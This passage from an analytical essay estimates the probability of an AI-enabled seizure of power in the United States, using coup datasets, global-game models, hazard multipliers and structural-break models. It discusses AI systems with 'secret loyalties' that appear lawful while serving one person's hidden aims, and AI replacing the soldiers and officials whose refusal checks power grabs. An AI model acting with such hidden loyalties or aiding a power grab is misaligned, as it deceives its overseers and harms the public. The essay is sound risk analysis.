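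80,000 Hours describes a slower hypothetical scenario in which a company's AI matches human scientists at AI research in 2029, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032, and a few executives are able to take control by 2035. The six years are an illustration rather than an estimate, and the window would cover only part of them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The paper does not discuss how long a country would be exposed to an AI-enabled coup, and its argument could imply a longer or a shorter window. Slow institutions would take longer to hand work to AI, which would delay the window's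 opening, and longer to adopt safeguards, which would delay its closing. The window would be longer only if the safeguards were delayed more than the handover of work.

There is some reason to think safeguards would lag behind military adoption of AI. Davidson expects military competition to drive adoption as soon as the technology is reliable, while safeguards often need legislation or new oversight bodies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of slow official procedure in an emergency. American regulators held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, and their rules required at least 15 days' public notice. The paper argues that AI could produce a century's technological progress in under a decade while such schedules stay much the same.

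Davidson expects the danger to pass, but this depends on safeguards lasting. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove inconvenient safeguards. The window could then close and reopen, or never close. A hazard of 0.0177 a year gives a probability of 41% over 30 years, so someone who expects no end to the danger cannot accept both that hazard and Davidson's 10% for the same period.

### Current evidence on the pace

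The best evidence that the window will open early is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal performance data, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

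According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that data on public models alone could fit a single jump in capability with no lasting change in pace. Data on unreleased models make that reading harder to defend.

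A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers' work, equivalent by Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of their product, so doubling or tripling it through labour alone requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. If this acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

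Lifland and colleagues, who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Most of their methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Anthropic's research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

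This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasts rely heavily on data from one company. The forecasters have also just been badly surprised. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's work. They have not settled on an explanation. The surprise is a good reason to make the expected date earlier but keep a wide range around it.

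Google DeepMind's evidence suggests a slower pace. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's role in improving its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). These statements do not necessarily conflict, because AI could be contributing a great deal while overall progress stays on its old trend. The October report is more useful because it describes measured progress.

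Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that success on well-defined tasks, which METR mostly measured, carries over to open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers leading AI agents wrote.

None of these forecasts directly gives a date for the window to open. In Davidson's fastest scenario, from July 2025, AI research is automated by mid-2028 and a seizure of power follows two years later. Lifland and colleagues now think AI research will probably be automated in 2027, so with the same two-year gap, a seizure of power could come as early as 2029. But Davidson said only that he could not rule out his scenario, and he noted that AI is much better at coding than at controlling robots. The date when AI research is automated is therefore closer to the earliest plausible date for the window to open than to the most likely one.

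### Averaging over the length

Suppose the window is equally likely to last two, five or ten years, and the hazard during it is 0.0177 a year. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Length of the window | Cumulative hazard | Probability of a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.035 | 3.5% |
| 5 years | 0.089 | 8.5% |
| 10 years | 0.177 | 16% |
| Average of the three probabilities | | 9.4% |

The average length is 5.7 years. Using that single figure in the formula gives 9.5%, almost the same as the average of the three probabilities. With a hazard this low, the probability rises nearly in proportion to length, so the expected length matters far more than the spread around it. Ignoring the spread causes an error of roughly half the squared hazard times the variance of the length, which here is less than 0.2 percentage points. At an illustrative hazard of 10% a year, averaging the probabilities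 gives 40% and using the average length gives 43%, a large enough difference to make averaging the probabilities worthwhile.

A forecaster should not use the most likely window length in place of the expected length. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the window lasts three years and a 10% chance that safeguards keep failing and it lasts 30. The most likely length gives a risk of 5.2%, while averaging the risk over both possibilities gives 8.8%. Nearly half of that 8.8% comes from the unlikely 30-year window. This calculation assumes that each extra year adds risk, so it does not apply to a single-opportunity model.

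### Averaging over the start

The window may also open after the forecast date, or never. The simplest correction is to multiply the estimate by the probability that it opens before that date. If that probability is 80%, the 9.4% becomes 7.5%.

This is still too high if some windows would run past the forecast date. Only the years before that date count. If the window opens at time S, lasts L years and the forecast ends at time D, the number of years that count is

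W = the smaller of L and D − S,

or zero if the window opens after D. The forecaster calculates 1 − exp(−hW) for each combination of start and length, then takes the average, weighted by how likely each combination is.

The next table applies this to a forecast through 2036, using the same three window lengths. The probabilities of the window opening are illustrative. The 30% for 2028 is below Lifland and colleagues' range for AI that can do all white-collar work by then, because armies also need robots and institutions need time to adopt the technology.

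| Window opens at the start of | Probability | Years left to the end of 2036 | Risk if it opens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 9 | 8.9% |
| 2030 | 30% | 7 | 7.9% |
| 2034 | 20% | 3 | 4.6% |
| 2037 or later, or never | 20% | 0 | 0% |

The weighted average is 5.9%, compared with 7.5% from the simpler method. The baseline risk in the years outside the window would add about 0.4 percentage points. Lifland and colleagues also assume in their dates that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If the table's probabilities rest on the same assumption, a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays the window's opening beyond 2036 would reduce the 5.9% to 4.5%.

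The table treats the window's start and length as independent, which they may not be. Suppose the window is equally likely to open in 2028 or 2032, and equally likely to last two years or ten. If an early window is always short and a late one always long, the risk by the end of 2036 is 6.0%. If the pairing is reversed, the risk is 9.1%, with the same possible dates and lengths. An early window could be the long one if AI arrives before institutions are ready and they take years to catch up. It could be the short one if rapid progress also produces safeguards soon, while slower progress delays both the danger and the response.

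## How much the rate changes when rulers need fewer people

The hazard during the window is the baseline rate times the hazard multiplier. The multiplier of 26 in the earlier examples came from working backwards from Davidson's guesses. A forecaster can instead build a multiplier by estimating how AI would change the number of attempts to seize power and their chance of success.

### Attempts and successes

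The annual hazard of a successful seizure of power is

h = a × p,

where a is the rate of attempts and p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. In the Cline Center's data, a is 7.8% a year and p is 45%, which gives 3.5%. If AI multiplies the rate of attempts by one number and the chance of success by another, the hazard multiplier is the product of the two. Three times as many attempts, each twice as likely to succeed, make a multiplier of 6.

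The chance of success cannot exceed 1, but the rate of attempts has no upper limit because several groups can try in the same year. The hazard is also a rate and can exceed 1, so the multiplier applies to it and not to the final probability.

### A model of who joins

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, by the economists Matthew Baker, Khaled Eltokhy and Weichao Guo, models how the success of an attempt at regime change depends on participation. The model is a "global game", in which each person has slightly different information about the regime's strength when deciding whether to join.

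The model has two stages. In the first, everyone sees the benefit, b, that participants would gain from a successful coup. If b is zero or less, nobody attempts a coup. If b is positive, an attempt takes place and each person decides whether to join. Someone who joins a successful coup gains b, and someone who joins a failed one loses 1. Those who stay out neither gain nor lose anything.

The attempt succeeds if the share of people who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. A regime with θ at or below 0 falls even if nobody joins, and a regime with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. In between, the outcome depends on whether people expect others to join.

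The result is simplest in the limiting case where everyone's information is almost exact. Consider a person who is just undecided. They know the regime's strength very closely, but they don't know whether other people's information is slightly more or less encouraging than their own. They therefore treat every level of participation from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so they see a probability of 1 − θ that enough people will join. Joining and staying out are equally attractive when

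(1 − θ) × b = θ × 1.

Solving for θ gives a threshold of b/(1 + b). A coup succeeds if the regime's strength, θ, is at or below this threshold and fails otherwise. If the benefit of success equals the cost of failure, regimes with a strength of up to 0.5 fall. If the benefit is three times the cost, the threshold rises to 0.75. The threshold stays below 1 however large the benefit is.

This formalizes the cooperation mechanism. A regime with a strength of 0.6 would fall if 60% of people joined, but it survives when b is 1 because too few people trust the others to join.

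### What the record shows about participation

Baker and colleagues had no direct measure of how many people joined each coup, so they used labels in the Cline Center's data. They treated conspiracies as weak attacks, with under 10% participation, and popular revolts as strong attacks, with over 90%.

| Participation | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 198 | 0 | 0% |
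| Intermediate | 559 | 305 | 55% |
| Strong | 82 | 71 | 87% |

The table's zero success rate for conspiracies is true by definition, because the Cline Center uses the label only for "thwarted conspiracies", the plots that the authorities stopped. A plot that succeeded would have gone into a different category, however few people took part. The zero is therefore not evidence that small groups have no chance, or that AI could greatly improve their chances by replacing participants.

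The 87% figure for strong attacks is probably too high because of a milder version of the same problem. According to a Wikipedia editor's draft, SamuelRiv's *List of coups and coup attempts*, an earlier edition of the Center's codebook defines a popular revolt as an "irregular regime change", so the data may leave out revolts that did not change the regime. The data do include 11 failures, which shows that the Center's coders did not apply the definition strictly.

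In the remaining comparison, between intermediate and strong attacks, mass participation is associated with a success rate 1.6 times as high, a much weaker relationship than in the full table. Participation may not cause even this difference, since crowds are more likely to turn out against a government that is already collapsing.

The conspiracies are still some evidence about AI, which could let plotters use fewer accomplices. If fewer accomplices meant fewer leaks, some of these plots would have gone ahead. If all 198 had, and had succeeded as often as the other attempts (59%), there would have been 492 successful coups instead of 376, a multiplier of 1.3 from better secrecy alone.

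### Replacing participants

Suppose that AI does some of the work that participants would otherwise have to do. Let s be the participation that AI supplies, measured on the same scale as θ, so that an s of 0.25 is worth a quarter of all potential participants. An attempt then succeeds if the people who join and the AI together reach θ, and the condition for success becomes

θ ≤ b/(1 + b) + s.

The extra term is an illustration, not part of Baker and colleagues' model. If AI also helps the government's defenders, s is the plotters' gain minus the defenders' gain, and it can be negative.

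Converting s into a probability requires knowing how regime strength varies. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues fit, which ignores all differences between countries, strength follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 1. This reproduces the historical success rate of 45%. An s of 0.5 raises the success rate to 64%, or 1.4 times the historical rate, and an s of 1 raises it to 80%, or 1.8 times. Even AI that does the work of every potential participant does not guarantee success, because some regimes in the model are too strong for everyone combined.

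These multipliers may be too low for a small s, because the limiting case leaves out a feedback. In the fuller model, people have only a rough idea of the regime's strength. When they think it has weakened, they also expect others to join, which makes joining more attractive. Baker and colleagues simulate a drop of about 0.07 in average regime strength. Successful coups rise from 173 to 200, or by 15%, whereas the limiting case would give about 6%. By making the regime look beatable, AI might therefore help plotters well before it could replace most of the people they need.

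Even with feedback, however, the success rate cannot exceed 100%. Since 45% of past attempts succeeded, the rate can still rise by a factor of no more than 2.2. This limit already allows for better secrecy, because the 45% figure counts foiled conspiracies as attempts.

A multiplier of 26 would therefore require about 12 times as many attempts, even if every one succeeded. In the average country, the rate of attempts would rise from 7.8 to about 91 per 100 years, which is hard to believe. But unlike the United States, the average country has a history of coups.

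### The attempts that nobody makes

The ceiling of 2.2 comes from actual attempts, and people choose when to make them. *coups and regimes* argues that plotters would not act without some assurance of success, since failure can mean severe punishment for them and sometimes for their families. This would explain why about half of coups succeed even though they occur in only 4% of country-years. The argument cannot be entirely right, because Venezuela had 13 attempts and no successes in the same data. But where failure is nearly certain, most potential plotters presumably don't make an attempt.

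Success rates among recorded attempts are weak evidence about those places. The relevant figure is the hidden success rate, the chance that an attempt would have succeeded in a year when nobody tried. If that rate is 0.5%, the success multiplier can be at most 200, instead of at most 2.2.

The table uses the illustrative s to show how much difference this makes. It compares the average country, whose mean regime strength is 0.40, with an invented, strongly defended country whose mean is 3. Everything else is the same, including the benefits of a coup.

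| Participation supplied by AI (s) | Success, average country | Multiplier | Success, strongly defended country | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 1 | 0.35% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 1.2 | 0.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1.4 | 1.4% | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 73% | 1.6 | 2.5% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.8 | 4.4% | 12 |

The strongly defended country remains much safer, but its risk grows by a larger factor. AI that did the work of every participant would multiply the chance of success by 12. The factor would be about 5 with a mean strength of 2, and about 30 with a mean strength of 4. A forecaster cannot measure which mean strength is right, because the strength of a regime that nobody attacks is unobservable.

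America's baseline rate of 0.1% a year rules out some hidden success rates. If the hidden success rate is 0.35%, somebody would like to seize power in about 28% of years but would almost never act on it. A mean strength of 4 implies a hidden success rate of 0.012%, which would require more than eight such occasions a year, and this model allows only one. The lowest hidden success rate the model allows is therefore 0.1%, with somebody wanting to seize power every year. Replacing every participant would then multiply the hidden success rate by about 18. These results depend on the bell curve, and a different curve could give quite different multipliers for very strong regimes.

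AI may also increase the number of attempts, possibly suddenly. In Baker and colleagues' model, a person joins if they think the chance of success is at least 1/(1 + b). Applied to a would-be leader whose prize is worth nine times the cost of failing (b = 9), this gives a minimum of 10%. If AI raised that leader's chance from 0.1% to 9%, there would still be no attempt, but a further rise to 11% would produce one. A few years without an attempt at the start of the window would therefore be weak evidence that AI had not increased the danger.

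A country may also have few coup attempts because few people in it want to seize power. Officers who value democracy would not attempt a coup even if it were sure to succeed. In that case, AI would produce few new attempts, and any attempt might already have a fairly high chance of success.

Baker and colleagues' results can't show which explanation fits the United States. Their model assumes that coup attempts depend only on the benefits of a coup, so weakening the regime never increases the number of attempts. When they simulated the weakening described above, the number stayed at 398. This result follows from the model's design and isn't evidence that plotters ignore their chances of success.

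### Rank and defection

History offers some comparisons between plotters who needed to win over many people and plotters who already controlled many. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) records 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and classifies them by the leaders' position. "Elite officers" are members of the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas. All others are "combat officers", including generals who have no share in political power.

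Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%, a ratio of 2.6. If AI had let every combat officer succeed as often as an elite officer, the total number of successful coups would have risen from 229 to about 364, a multiplier of 1.6. The true effect of position is probably smaller than the 2.6 ratio, because elite officers are better placed to know when a government is weak and so may also pick better moments.

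*Seizing power* (Singh 2014) draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants to explain such differences. According to a review in War on the Rocks, the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana mostly backed the side they thought would win, regardless of which side they agreed with. Albrecht and colleagues cite Singh's argument that low-ranking plotters lack the "soft power" to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. Singh's data cover 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded.

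If Singh is right, plotters mostly need other officers to believe that resistance is hopeless. A visible force of obedient machines could create that belief even if it were too small to defeat the whole army. This is the same feedback as in the fuller version of the global game, and it is another reason to expect success rates to rise before AI can replace most soldiers. But if the government controls the machines, the belief could favour the government instead.

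People can also refuse to cooperate after the plotters have taken the capital. *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, examines cases in which citizens mobilised against a coup. It finds that successful defence relies on widespread mobilisation, alliances, nonviolent discipline and a refusal to recognise the plotters' authority. In most of the cases, people had planned little beforehand. AI would weaken this kind of resistance for the same reason it would weaken strikes.

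ICNC chose cases where people resisted, so the study can't show what share of all coups resistance stops. But the multiplier depends on that share in a simple way. Suppose that refusal by soldiers, officials and citizens stops a fraction d of the seizures of power that would otherwise succeed. Removing it multiplies the number of successes by

1/(1 − d).

If refusal stops half of would-be seizures of power, the multiplier is 2. If it stops 90%, the multiplier is 10, and a multiplier of 26 needs 96%. Among recorded attempts, the share stopped by refusal, d, cannot be higher than 55%, because the other 45% succeeded. This again limits the multiplier to 1/(1 − 0.55), or 2.2. Anyone who uses a larger multiplier has to believe that refusal works mostly by deterrence, stopping seizures that leaders considered but never tried. That is plausible for the United States, but no dataset records such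 decisions.

### When AI helps one route and blocks another

So far the multiplier has been the same for all seizures of power. An automated army that obeys the president could make coups less likely and an incumbent takeover more likely. Officers who wanted to remove the president would face machines they could not win over. The president would have fewer officers to fear and would need the agreement of fewer of them.

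In the average country, adding 0.5 to the government's strength (s = −0.5) cuts the success rate of coups from 45% to 27%, a multiplier of 0.6. Coup attempts would probably fall too, since plotters could see that their chances were worse.

Forethought describes how the army might come to obey the president in this way. In its scenario, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. This could happen even if nobody was planning a takeover when the government bought the robots.

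The net multiplier is the average of the multipliers for each route, weighted by each route's share of the baseline rate. Suppose that AI halves the hazard of coups, multiplies that of incumbent takeovers by five and leaves civil wars and invasions unchanged. With Polity's shares of 44%, 49% and 8%, the net multiplier is

(0.44 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 5 + 0.08 × 1) ÷ 1.01 = 2.7.

Dividing by 1.01 corrects for the rounded shares adding up to 101%. With Freedom House's shares, the net multiplier is 3.9. It is 4.1 if incumbents account for 80% of the American baseline and coups for the other 20%, an illustrative split in line with Svolik's finding about old democracies.

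In all these examples the number of coups falls while the total risk rises, so a decline in coups during the window would not by itself be reassuring. If coups halve, and Polity's shares of coups and incumbent takeovers are used, AI would have to make incumbent takeovers 53 times as likely to produce a net multiplier of 26.

AI could instead help plotters inside the army more than the president. If it multiplied coups by five and halved incumbent takeovers, the net multiplier would be 2.5 with Polity's shares. Who benefits depends largely on who controls the systems. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Such a rule would limit s for both presidents and generals. In the strongly defended country, holding s at 0.25 instead of 1 would reduce the multiplier from 12 to 2.

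### A multiplier for the United States

The historical record directly supports a multiplier of about 2. This is close to the ceiling of 2.2 for recorded coups, and a little more than the 1.6 that results from giving combat officers the success rate of elite officers. It would suit a forecaster who thinks that AI will help people who would have attempted a seizure of power anyway, but will not lead others to attempt one.

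A larger multiplier depends on the hidden success rate. In the strongly defended country, if s rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 during the window, the success multiplier averages about 7.5. Starting s at 0.5 fits a window that opens when AI can do most of the work of the army or the civil service. Applying this figure to the United States assumes that incumbent takeovers respond to AI much as the coups in the model do. If AI halved the hazard of coups and coups made up a fifth of the baseline, the net figure would fall to about 6.

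Getting from 7.5 to 26 takes about 3.5 times as many attempts, so in the strongly defended country somebody would have to try to seize power in almost every year of the window. This puts 26 near the top of a reasonable range. It is still possible, because feedback between participants could raise success rates faster than the limiting case implies, and fewer attempts would then be needed. A central value of 8 is easier to defend, but it is a judgement that rests on an invented regime strength.

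| Hazard multiplier | What it assumes | Five-year probability at a baseline of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI helps people who would have tried anyway | 1.0% |
| 8 | AI replaces most participants in a strongly defended country | 3.9% |
| 26 | AI also causes several times as many attempts | 12% |

The definition of the window already accounts for the possibility that AI systems will reliably refuse to help with a power grab, so that possibility is no reason to lower these values. The multiplier should account for refusals that work only some of the time, through a lower s.

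### When to add a hazard instead

Multiplying the baseline rate assumes that AI makes existing dangers worse in proportion to their size. This makes sense for generals and presidents, who have seized power before, and more often where institutions were weak. It makes less sense for a route with no history. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of "secret loyalties", meaning AI systems that appear to follow the law while serving one person's hidden aims. No AI company's chief executive has ever taken over a country this way, so this route contributes nothing to the baseline rate, and its contribution is still zero after multiplying by 26. The same is true of Davidson's self-built hard power.

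For such routes, a forecaster should add a separate hazard, g, to the multiplied baseline:

hazard in the window = m × h + g.

The next table compares the two forms for three American baseline rates. The added hazard of 0.7% a year is illustrative, and it makes the two forms agree at the central rate.

| Annual baseline rate | Five years, multiplier of 8 | Five years, 0.7% a year added |
|---|---|---|
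| 0.04% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.4% | 15% | 5.4% |

A tenfold difference in the baseline rate changes the result ninefold with a multiplier, but only 1.5-fold with an added hazard. If most of the danger comes from routes with no historical precedent, America's baseline rate matters very little, and the forecast depends almost entirely on g.

A forecaster can choose between a multiplier and an added hazard by comparing countries. A multiplier suits a route that would be more dangerous in a country with weak courts and a politicised army. If the danger depends mainly on whether a country is home to a leading AI company, an added hazard is better. A multiplier of 26 applied everywhere raises Mali's risk by far more percentage points than America's, although Mali has no company that could build secretly loyal systems for its army.

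Using both forms together can count the same danger twice. Davidson's 10% covers every kind of AI-enabled coup, including one led by the head of an AI company, so the multiplier of 26 already includes g. The multipliers of 2 and 8 don't include it, because they come from a model of coups and from coup records. A forecaster who uses 2 or 8 and thinks the head of an AI company could plausibly seize power has to estimate g separately, with no historical rate to start from.

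## Allowing for a break with the historical pattern

Multiplying the baseline rate assumes that the old process continues at a higher level, and that whatever made America safer than other countries still protects it. AI might remove some of that protection, such as the loyalty of soldiers. To allow for this, a forecaster needs a model with a structural break, which uses a different hazard after the break than before it.

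### Change points and switching

In a change-point model, the hazard moves to a new level at some date and stays there. In a switching model, it can move back and forth between a low state and a high state. A single transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving between the states from one year to the next, covers both models:

| | Low state next year | High state next year |
|---|---|---|
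| **Low state this year** | 1 − r | r |
| **High state this year** | c | 1 − c |

Here r is the annual probability of a break and c is the annual probability of a return to the low state. The hazard of a seizure of power is h₁ in the low state and h₂ in the high state. A spell in the high state lasts 1/c years on average, and in the long run a country spends a share r/(r + c) of its time there. If c is zero, the country never returns to the low state and the model has a single change point.

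An r of 6.9% compounds to a 30% chance of a break within five years. If c is 20%, some countries that enter the high state leave it again, so a country's chance of being in it at the end of the fifth year is only 20%.

The switching method became well known through economics. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated an economy's average growth rate as occasionally jumping between levels. Nobody observes the jumps directly, so the method infers them from the growth figures. In postwar American data, Hamilton found repeated shifts between growth and contraction, and a typical recession permanently lowered output by 3%. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, compares a simple two-state version with the official recession dates. Those dates imply growth of 4.5% a year in expansions and a 95% chance that an expansion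 continues into the next quarter. Fitting the model to the growth figures alone gives very similar values.

Political scientists have adapted these models to their own data. Park (2010), in *Structural Change in U.S. Presidents' Use of Force*, used a change-point model for event counts to examine whether presidents' use of force abroad has changed since the nineteenth century. The same kind of model could be fitted to annual coup counts. Park (2012), in *A Unified Method for Dynamic and Cross‐Sectional Heterogeneity*, deals with panel data, which follow many countries over time. Most panel methods, including country fixed effects, assume that the unmeasured differences between countries never change. Park offers a way to test that assumption and, for cases where it fails, hidden Markov models (models with unobserved states, like Hamilton's). AI could create such a case, because America might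 lose an unmeasured source of protection while its income and democratic history stayed the same.

Finding a break in coup data is harder than finding a recession in growth data. Park and Yamauchi describe the general problem as distinguishing structural changes from minor shifts that are only noise. If the world averages five coups a year, about one year in four will have three or fewer by chance. Economists also get a new growth figure every quarter and have many recessions to learn from, while most countries go decades without a coup.

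### Breaks in the historical record

The clearest recent candidate is the fall in coups after the Cold War. Treisman's models estimate how much the hazard changed after 1989, holding income, growth and other predictors constant:

| Record | Coups against democracies | Incumbent takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | × 0.28 | × 1.63 |
| Freedom House | × 0.41 | × 1.94 |
| Lexical Index | × 0.49 | × 2.80 |

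In all three records the hazard of a coup fell by at least half, while the hazard of an incumbent takeover rose. A break can therefore make one route to power rarer and another more common. But none of the six estimates is statistically significant, and the three records cover many of the same events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The cause of the decline is also unclear. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* lists possible explanations: stronger governments, weaker incentives to rebel, and changes in information or in how plotters coordinate. The cause affects whether the decline will last. Africa's run of coups since 2020 suggests that at least part of the decline was reversible, which fits a switching model better than a single change point.

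The interwar years are the main example of a break in the dangerous direction. Treisman describes the retreats from democracy after its first two waves of expansion as far more pronounced than anything since the third wave, which began in the 1970s. Many scholars blame the Great Depression for the failures of the 1930s, but it can't explain every interwar failure, since Mussolini began dismantling Italian democracy in October 1922 and German invasions ended several other democracies.

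Treisman's estimates for the United States have moved much further than the 1989 figures. With Polity's data, the estimated hazard reached about 1 in 25 at several points in the nineteenth century, around the Civil War and in the Gilded Age, which is about 100 times the estimate for recent years. With V-Dem's data, it rose as high as 1 in 8 in the 1930s, about 180 times the recent estimate.

The peaks in the American hazard are not evidence of a structural break, because Treisman's model applies the same coefficients to every year. The hazard changes only when growth, income, democratic experience and the other predictors change. The peaks are the model's estimates for a young or economically troubled democracy, so they help in judging how high a hazard could go after a break, but not how likely a break is. American democracy also survived both periods.

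### Whether AI could end the conditions for democracy

A more fundamental argument for a break is that modern democracy depends on economic and military conditions that AI could remove. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, points out that dictatorship was the normal form of government for most of the five thousand years since states first appeared. Democracy became common only in the past two centuries, alongside industrialisation. Garfinkel suggests that industrial elites had less to fear from voters than landowners did, because factories are harder to divide up than estates. They also had more to fear from denying workers the vote, because workers had gathered in cities and armies relied on ordinary people. Automation would make labour less valuable and remove much of the elites' reason to accept democracy.

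von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on the military side of this argument. Rulers who needed mass armies found it easier to raise them when they also extended political rights, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. The vote made promises to soldiers more credible, since people who could vote could hold the government to those promises after the war. Wars also required higher taxes, for which citizens demanded a say. A government with automated weapons would need fewer soldiers, though it might still need taxpayers.

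Democracy has already survived the loss of one of these conditions in some countries. The United States, for example, ended conscription in 1973 without restricting the right to vote. But the government still depended on volunteers, officials and taxpayers, so this is only weak evidence about what would happen if AI replaced most of them at once.

Oil-rich states are a closer comparison, because a government with large oil revenues needs less from its citizens. In Treisman's Freedom House model, a tenfold increase in oil and gas income per person roughly doubles the hazard of losing "free" status. The effect isn't statistically significant in the other records. A doubling would be small next to the peaks in Treisman's American estimates. But oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and police, so the comparison probably understates what full automation could do.

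In Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), the political scientist David Stasavage says that early forms of democracy emerged independently in many societies, including among the Huron people of North America, though many of them later declined. If he is right, democracy does not require industrialisation. But rulers in those societies also depended on other people's work and willingness to fight, so his examples do not show that democracy can survive without that dependence.

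Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* instead attributes democracy's rises and falls to the balance of power between states. Democracies multiplied in ancient Greece as Athens grew stronger, and again when the United States and its allies gained the advantage late in the Cold War. On this view, which countries are most powerful should matter more to a forecaster than how many jobs AI has automated.

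*Why Democracies Survive* uses evidence from 1920 to 2019 to argue that wealth and competition between parties make democracies more durable than they look. It finds that democracies that backslid have survived more often than they have broken down, and it argues that new autocracies are unlikely "absent permissive material conditions". Von Knebel cites a much more pessimistic result from Boese and colleagues, in which only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once a move towards autocracy had begun. The two findings may differ because researchers disagree about how much decline counts as the start of such a move.

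The evidence on wealth is the most reassuring for the United States, but it is also where a structural break would matter most. Treisman notes that an educated and well-connected population can monitor leaders and resist their power grabs. If that is why wealth has protected democracy, AI could weaken the protection by making popular resistance less effective, even while making the country richer. A model fitted to past data would then give a lower risk estimate because of the extra income.

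These arguments make a break plausible, but they are little help in judging whether it would come within a few years. Garfinkel gives about a 4-in-5 chance that a much smaller share of people will live under democracy a thousand years from now, assuming people still exist and govern themselves. If the risk were constant over the thousand years, it would be only 0.8% for any five-year period. A constant risk makes little sense if automation is the cause, so a forecast for the next few years needs its own estimate of when AI could replace the people rulers depend on.

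### Calculating the probability with a break

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a break during the next five years, equally likely to come at any time in that period. The annual hazard starts at 0.0007, Treisman's V-Dem estimate for the United States, and rises to 0.05 after the break. The 30% and the 0.05 are illustrative.

If the break comes after u years of a T-year forecast, the cumulative hazard is h₁u + h₂(T − u). Averaging the chance of survival over all values of u from 0 to T gives the probability of a seizure of power when a break occurs:

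1 − [exp(−h₁T) − exp(−h₂T)] ÷ [(h₂ − h₁)T].

With these inputs the result is 11.7%. Without a break, the five-year probability is 0.35%. The overall probability is therefore

0.3 × 11.7% + 0.7 × 0.35% = 3.7%.

More than nine-tenths of this comes from the 30% of cases with a break. A quick approximation is to multiply the chance of a break by the hazard after it and by half the length of the forecast, since a break comes halfway through on average. That gives 0.3 × 0.05 × 2.5, or 3.75%.

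A constant multiplier of about 11 would produce the same five-year probability, but the break model, like an added hazard, depends much less on the baseline rate. If the baseline rises from 0.0004 to 0.004, the probability rises only from 3.6% to 5.1%. The hazard of 0.05 after the break already includes AI's effect, so a forecaster should not also apply a multiplier for AI to it.

The five-year probability depends moderately on whether the break is permanent. With a constant 6.9% annual chance of a permanent break, it is 3.9%, slightly more than 3.7% because breaks come a little earlier on average. If the high state lasted only five years on average, it would be 3.1%.

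The choice of the two illustrative numbers matters far more:

| Annual hazard after the break | 10% chance of a break | 30% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| 0.125 | 2.9% | 8.0% | 16% |

### Why earlier data cannot give the later hazard

The probability of seeing N years without a breakdown before a break in the pattern is exp(−h₁N), where h₁ is the earlier hazard. The later hazard, h₂, does not appear in this expression, so every value of h₂ fits those years equally well. America's 235 such years can lower a forecaster's estimate of h₁, but they contain no information about h₂ unless the forecaster assumes a connection between the two. One such assumption is a hazard multiplier, which sets h₂ = m × h₁.

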